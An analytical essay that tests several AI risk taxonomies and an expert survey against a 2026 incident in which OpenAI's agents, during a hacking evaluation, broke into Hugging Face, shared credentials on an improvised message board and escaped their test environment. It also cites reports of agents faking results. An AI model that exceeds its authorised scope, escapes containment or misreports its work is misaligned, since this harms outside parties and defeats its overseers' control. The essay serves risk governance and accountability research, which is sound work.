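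Other break-ins of 2026 may need to be classified differently. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. If somebody connects a test to the internet by mistake, an agent told to attack a practice target may, without disobeying, reach a real one that it can't distinguish from the practice target. Such a case would belong almost entirely under organizational risks. The Hugging Face attack doesn't, because the agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task.

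### What OpenAI expected and what it should have expected

If the attack had done damage on the scale that TASRA requires, the first question would be easy to answer, since OpenAI trained both models, launched all the agents and ran the test. The answer to the second depends on how one describes the main model. OpenAI at first called it "an even more capable pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

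A company expects a future product to have a major impact on society, but it may not expect that of a prototype used by a few researchers. Calling the system a future product therefore leads to the question about risk, while calling it a prototype leads to Type 2, "bigger than expected". Rewording a company's statement shouldn't change the type of a disaster. It can do so here because the question about impact comes before the question about risk in the tree, and a prototype can be very risky even if nobody plans to sell it.

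If the analyst reaches the third question, her answer depends on which decision she is classifying. In early May, OpenAI had little reason to expect that its agents would attack anyone. By 7 July, when it resumed the tests, some of its staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal server. They had also blocked the route the agents had used, and may have thought this was enough. The decision to resume looks more like Type 3, "worse than expected", than Type 4, "willful indifference", though it is closer to Type 4 than the GPT-4o update was.

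California's lawsuit takes a harsher view, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and saying that OpenAI knowingly tested its models without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These are separate accusations, and TASRA's tree accounts for only the second, because it classifies cases by what people expected rather than what they should have expected. If OpenAI knew that its tests put the public at substantial risk, the case is Type 4. If it didn't know but any careful company would have, the case stays in Type 2 or 3, along with accidents that nobody could have predicted.

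The July attack strengthens the case for asking whether a developer took reasonable precautions. OpenAI's managers apparently didn't know about the message board, partly because information about it never reached them. Under TASRA, poor communication inside the company makes the classification milder, but a court judging negligence would probably treat it as part of the fault.

Some of OpenAI's critics blur the distinction in *ARCHES* between voluntary and involuntary deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model", according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a joint demand by 15 states. OpenAI had tested the model badly but had not released it, at least in the ordinary sense. The distinction matters because bad testing calls for stricter rules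 about testing, while a reckless release would call for stricter rules about sales.

In November, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the state's lawsuit, which seeks an order against OpenAI and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court had yet decided who was liable. A public interest law group had already sued in September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the September suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

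### When developer and evaluator share a test

OpenAI was not the only organization whose work made the attack possible:

| Party | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models, their training, the test environment and the decision to continue |
| ExploitGym's creators | Some tasks that were unintentionally impossible |
| JFrog, a software company | Server software with flaws that nobody had discovered |
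| Hugging Face and some of its users | Flaws in a data-processing system, and exposed credentials |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | An application that anyone could use without logging in |

If an analyst asked whether one group was accountable for every system involved, the answer would be no, and the attack would fall under Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". That would be strange, because JFrog had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and Hugging Face was the victim. The analyst can avoid this result by counting only those who built the AI system, adapted it or gave it orders, which leaves OpenAI.

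That rule gives a less definite answer when the developer hires someone else to run the test, which is no longer unusual. Incidents that year with models from Meta and Google involved an outside evaluator, Irregular. Wijk and colleagues, citing a report by AISI on its own cyber tests, point out that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

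In a shared test, the developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards it has removed, while the evaluator sets the task and controls the model's connection to the outside world. The developer may reasonably assume that the evaluator's environment is secure, and the evaluator may reasonably assume that the developer would have mentioned it if the model tended to look for ways out. If the model then escapes, both can truthfully say that they expected no substantial risk.

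It is debatable whether the two companies form a "unified group". They have a contract and a common purpose, which suggests that they do, but neither can tell the other how to run its business. If they are not a unified group, the harm is Type 1, and a worldwide oversight body would be far too large a remedy for their failure to agree on a network setting.

Going through the tree once for each party, as with Anthropic and the spies, works better because it at least shows what each party knew. A more practical remedy is for the two parties to agree before the test who must contain the model, who will monitor it and who can stop it. This will matter more as outside testing spreads, because each outside evaluator adds another set of computers from which a model might escape.

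### The test as a source of danger

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that an evaluation can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. For instance, a badly run test of self-proliferation could end in real proliferation. OpenAI was testing cyber-offence rather than self-proliferation, but its test of whether agents could break into computers similarly ended with agents breaking into another company's computers.

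A threshold for releasing models would not have prevented the break-ins, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The danger arose earlier, while the company was still testing what the model could do. This is a problem for any scheme that starts with capability. To measure the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it plenty of time and set it hard problems. A badly aligned model is likely to misbehave under the same conditions.

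OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A model's propensity to attack therefore depends partly on its set-up, so a reassuring result from the public version of a product is poor evidence about the same model in a laboratory.

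Even a hundredfold reduction in the attack rate may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose 3% of 30,000 agents, or 900, would attack an outside system under laboratory conditions. A hundredfold reduction would still leave nine. In July, a single agent found the first working credentials, and hundreds of others then used what it shared.

The evaluation proposal's assumption of misuse or misalignment could help here if testers made it when designing the test and treated the model as an intruder already inside the building. They would then need someone watching with the authority to stop the run, and several independent barriers, since one unknown flaw could defeat any single barrier. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about barriers after the attack.

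It would also help to assess propensity before the most demanding capability tests rather than after. The best early evidence about propensity in this case came from ordinary training. The agent that left a note on 12 May was looking for a protein database, and its behavior showed something about how the model acts when it gets stuck, which a test of hacking skill was not designed to find.

### Pauses and a shelved model

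The measures that followed the break-ins were mostly responses to what models had done rather than to capabilities shown in tests. OpenAI stopped training the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. After the escape of 20 September, it announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A regulator tracking only capability thresholds could not have explained either decision.

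The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR asked companies to track these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

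Public lists of incidents may be far from complete. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, but had made only 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. The state has not yet proved this, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack. If the numbers are right, anyone estimating models' propensities from published incidents would have seen at most about a third of OpenAI's cases.

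OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difference between capability and propensity most clearly. OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, Astra, despite its Critical designation. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI was judging what the model tends to do, and could not have reached that judgment from a list of dangerous capabilities. It could not have reached it from TASRA either, because the model had done no harm that anyone could be held accountable for. GPT-6.1 Astra was also not a rogue AI by the overview's definition, because OpenAI could keep it off the market.

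The word "reliably" leaves open the hardest question, which is how reliable a model must be. A model that stayed within its scope 99.9% of the time would still leave it about ten times in 10,000 runs, even though that rate would sound safe to most people. Fewer than ten agents began the Hugging Face attack, so even that many failures could matter.

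## Attempts to combine the three ways of sorting

A company or regulator usually needs a single list of risks, so several later documents list the goals of AI systems, the responsibilities of people and dangerous capabilities together. The largest is the AI Risk Repository by Slattery and colleagues. An early version contained 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan. The 2026 edition has 1,725 entries and draws on all three schemes from 2023.

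### Why the repository has two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues found that some earlier writers had sorted risks by cause, meaning how, when or why a harm comes about, and others by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or fraud. They give TASRA as one example of sorting by cause.

The two ways of sorting did not fit into one list. "Diffusion of responsibility" could lead to a market crash, a polluted river or mass unemployment, so it doesn't belong under any single kind of harm. "Fraud" is a kind of harm, but the label doesn't indicate whether anyone could have prevented it before release. Slattery and colleagues therefore built two taxonomies and coded the entries under both wherever a source gave enough detail.

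The causal taxonomy adapts Yampolskiy's grid and asks three questions about each risk:

1. **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause it by a decision or action?
2. **Intent:** was it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
3. **Timing:** did it occur before or after the system was deployed?

Each question also has the answer "other", for risks that are unclear or fit both main answers. No answer corresponds directly to Yampolskiy's "independently" column, the one closest to rogue AI, but much of what that column covered falls under the answer "AI" to the first question.

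The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. It began as a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six areas, none of them a good fit for a system that pursues its own goals. Slattery and colleagues added a seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

They attributed 42% of the risks they could code to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest under "other". These shares show what people have written about, not how often each cause leads to harm. A danger that appears in 20 frameworks can count 20 times, even if it has never happened.

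### Where the schemes of 2023 ended up

Slattery and colleagues also list which codes each document received. The three schemes look quite different:

| Document | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human, AI | Intentional, unintentional, other | Before, after, other |
| Critch and Russell | Human, AI | Intentional, unintentional | After, other |
| Shevlane and colleagues | AI | Intentional | Before, after, other |

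The last row is surprising because the repository codes all of Shevlane and colleagues' risks as things an AI does intentionally. Shevlane and colleagues assume that harm could come from misuse or misalignment, and they deliberately leave open which it will be. The coding leaves out the terrorist or spy who might use the model. This may have happened because the coders recorded each risk as its source worded it, and a list of capabilities naturally describes what "the model" can do.

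The domain taxonomy preserves the proposal much better. Its subdomain for dangerous capabilities closely follows the list of nine, and that subdomain's definition allows for harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. The domain taxonomy therefore keeps the idea neutral about the cause, unlike the other taxonomy.

TASRA lost more because it sorts risks by who is accountable, and in its scheme that is never an AI. The repository first sorts risks by what caused the harm. MIT Sloan nevertheless describes this part of the taxonomy as the "entity responsible (human or AI)", and the AI Incident Database's page on the same taxonomy, *MIT*, uses similar words. A reader could easily conclude that AI systems are responsible for 42% of the risks, but the coders only meant that the sources described an AI as the cause.

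TASRA's distinctions about knowledge also become coarser. If an expected outcome counts as intentional, a company that sells a product it knows will cause pollution gets the same code as a terrorist. Critch and Russell put the company under Type 4 and the terrorist under Type 5. The coarser question does have an advantage for a careful laboratory that sees a small chance of disaster but doesn't expect one. An accident there would probably count as unintentional, whereas under TASRA it would be willful indifference.

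The domain taxonomy spreads TASRA's examples over several subdomains. Slattery and colleagues cite it under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" for criminals who cause mass harm, and under "competitive dynamics" for profit-seeking companies that tolerate pollution and mental illness. The second placement shifts the emphasis from what managers knew to the market they were in. Laboratory leaks and addictive products appear under "lack of capability or robustness", which fits addictive products poorly because people's inability to stop using them doesn't suggest a lack of capability.

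The domain taxonomy puts accountability under one of its 24 subdomains, "governance failure", which includes the difficulty of finding out who is liable when an AI system does harm. TASRA, by contrast, made accountability a question to ask about every harm.

### Rogue AI under three entries

The subdomain closest to rogue AI is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its definition includes the conflicting goal but doesn't require that people can no longer steer or stop the system. The boat in the racing game, which met only half of the overview's definition, fits this one completely.

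PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from the repository, includes some related cases. *Acquisition of a goal to harm society* covers ChaosGPT, and *Loss of control* quotes the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report. *Ethical Risks (Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future)* comes from a framework by the Chinese standards committee TC260.

| Entry | What it describes | Subdomain | Timing |
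|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Somebody gives an AI the goal of harming humanity | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Before deployment |
| Loss of control | Society can no longer constrain AI agents, partly because of pressure to delegate decisions to them | AI pursuing its own goals | After deployment |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | An AI gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control | AI pursuing its own goals | After deployment |

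ChaosGPT's codes are "human" for entity and "intentional" for intent. These codes resolve the overlap in the overview, which describes ChaosGPT as a rogue AI in its chapter on malicious use. The code for timing is less certain, because Slattery and colleagues treat a system as deployed once end users have it, and the language model behind ChaosGPT was already in public use. "Before deployment" is right only if the system is ChaosGPT itself, which had its goal from the start. The flash crash and the GPT-4o update raised the same difficulty.

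The other two entries share a subdomain, though they describe different ways of losing control. In one, people hand over decisions under pressure, and in the other an AI takes power against their will. The repository has a separate subdomain, "loss of human agency and autonomy", for people who delegate key decisions. But coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each entry, and they put the entry about handing over decisions, which mixes social and technical causes, in the subdomain on the AI's goals. An analyst who searched the subdomain on delegation would miss it.

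### Loss of control in two official documents

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists loss of control as a systemic risk. It defines this risk in terms of people's control over a model, which is the half of the rogue-AI definition that the repository's subdomain leaves out. The Code covers what the model pursues elsewhere, because it treats capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk.

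Shevlane and colleagues proposed that separation in 2023. Under the Code, a developer has to consider both what a model can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it tended to do.

The Code also settles part of the question of accountability in advance, since it is written for companies that provide general-purpose models. The provider is usually the party best able to test a model, but assigning it duties doesn't classify harm. Unlike TASRA, the Code doesn't distinguish a company that ignored a warning from one that never received any. The definition also focuses on a single model, so it doesn't fit the production web well, where the danger comes from many companies together.

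The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Bengio, sorts risks into three broad classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Rogue AI" is not one of the main classes, although Bengio defined the term in 2023, and the report treats loss of control as a malfunction. It also divides the cases covered by his wider definition, putting an AI that carries out a murderer's order under malicious use and one that escapes its developer under malfunctions.

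This division is easier to apply than Bengio's original category, but "malfunction" is a questionable word for the systems that worry him most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent and cooperative, as OpenAI had trained them to be. They malfunctioned only in the sense that they did something OpenAI didn't want. The malfunction category also includes both AI that is too weak to do its job and AI that is strong enough to resist its operators, and these problems need almost opposite remedies.

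Capability is not a class of risk in this scheme. The report first discusses what AI systems can do and then, separately, what harm might follow. None of the three classes depends on who is accountable either, although "malicious use" implies that a person is to blame.

Other recent schemes divide AI risk in similar ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists one with bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI, and another with misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Most such schemes have a class for bad people and a class for bad systems, so a case that involves both is still hard to place.

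### What 272 experts thought

None of these lists records who should act on each risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the repository, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how severe the harm might be in each of the 24 subdomains, who is vulnerable and who is responsible.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

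For severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The average probabilities of catastrophe for five of the risks were as follows:

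| Risk | No further measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a combined probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, for example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>).

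The categories also overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both of the first two risks in the table. If the two risks never overlapped, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them would be 42.5%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 21.5%. The survey can't show where the chance falls between these figures. This problem arises because the list treats a capability and one of its uses as separate dangers.

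### Responsible and vulnerable

The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on their responsibility for each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while members of the public and others affected by AI usually got 2 or 3. The vulnerability ratings were almost the reverse, with users and affected people at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk.

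Saeri and colleagues argue that this gap weakens the incentive to act. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the whole burden, while other people get most of the benefit. They note that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where the public is most exposed and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for safety. Those industries have mandatory standards and liability to make up for it, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

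The experts' answer is broader than TASRA's because it gives governments a large share of responsibility even when one company clearly created the technology. Sharing responsibility can also create what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which everyone is partly responsible and so nobody acts. Critch and Russell would recognise this danger. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the main responsibility should stay with developers and governance actors, and that other people's precautions should only add to theirs.

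The seven actors did not include AI itself, so an expert who believed that a misaligned system would be the immediate cause of a disaster still had to decide which people should prevent it. This improves on the phrase "entity responsible" because it separates the cause of a harm from the duty to address it.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues combines three things in its definition of responsibility: whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it contributes to the harm. A government might get a 5 because it has a duty to protect people, and a developer might also get a 5 because its model caused the damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the three separately, so a court or regulator couldn't tell from a rating which one the experts had in mind.

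The survey also can't replace TASRA's questions about what people knew and intended. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI user as anyone who uses or relies on AI without significantly modifying it. A fraudster who types requests into a chatbot and a patient who follows its bad advice are both users under this definition. Averaging their responsibility and vulnerability would misrepresent each of them.

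The probabilities need even more caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. They found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which could be the difference between 20% and 2%. The last round took place eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the ratings don't reflect what experts learned from it.

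The ratings of responsibility are probably more reliable, since experts don't have to predict anything to judge that a developer should test its models. Experts agreed most about who was most responsible and less about actors in the middle. Saeri and colleagues regard much of that disagreement as a matter of values, and more data will not settle how much blame a cloud provider deserves for what its customers' agents do.

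### A person or a machine?

Combining the schemes lets a regulator search the repository for everything on dangerous capabilities, then narrow the results to risks that arise before deployment. Slattery and colleagues found that just 13% of the coded risks arise before deployment and that only 7% of frameworks cover risks from several interacting AI systems. A list sorted in only one way could not have revealed both gaps. The July attack on Hugging Face involved both kinds of risk.

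However, a coder still has to decide the disputed question of whether the cause lies with the AI or with humans. For example, the repository's notes attribute generating harmful content to the AI and choosing poor training data to humans. The flattering version of GPT-4o involved both kinds of cause, because OpenAI trained it on a reward signal that favoured flattery and the model then encouraged people's delusions.

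The Hugging Face attack is even harder to classify, because two coders could both follow the definitions and enter it differently. One could agree with OpenAI's account of the attack and enter it as "AI, intentional, before deployment", because the agents chose the target in pursuit of a goal and most of them ran on an unreleased model. The other could agree with California's account and enter it as "human, unintentional, before deployment", because OpenAI ran a badly contained test.

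How the attack is coded could affect policy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. Either coding of this attack would lead to only some of the measures OpenAI needed.

Slattery and colleagues could fairly reply that their coders recorded how each source presented the cause of harm and did not judge the real cause themselves. That is the right method for a survey of other people's work. They also acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between people and AI, and that their taxonomy simplifies this. But the method can only reproduce the sources' assumptions, and it is unreliable when a source's wording doesn't reflect its argument, as with the evaluation proposal.

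The answer "other" is less useful than it could be, because a case whose joint cause is well understood gets the same code as one whose source gives no cause. MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reserves it for other or ambiguous causes, and the 2026 edition adds harm that arises from interaction between humans and AI. PromptRiskDB's *AI* quotes an entry that says a human, an AI or a combination of both may trigger a risk. That entry got no code, which was reasonable because it is a remark about risks and not a risk, but it describes many of the hard cases better than the codes do.

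A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody has formally tested whether outside coders would agree. The shares for AI and humans differ by only four percentage points, so moving about 30 of the 1,480 risks coded for cause from AI to humans would make them equal. The finding that writers blame AI slightly more often than they blame people is therefore too weak to support any policy.

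Adding more axes would not remove the difficulty. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), *Dimensional Characterization* describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including intent, competency and reach. One of the seven is "entity", so an analyst still has to choose between the person and the machine, or explain how they acted together.

A better record would allow several causes. For the Hugging Face attack, it could list OpenAI's decisions, the agents' behaviour and what the staff knew at each point. Such records take longer to write and are harder to count, and nobody could complete them for the many repository entries that describe harms that haven't happened. But investigators of real incidents often have this information, and recording only "human" or "AI" would leave most of it out.
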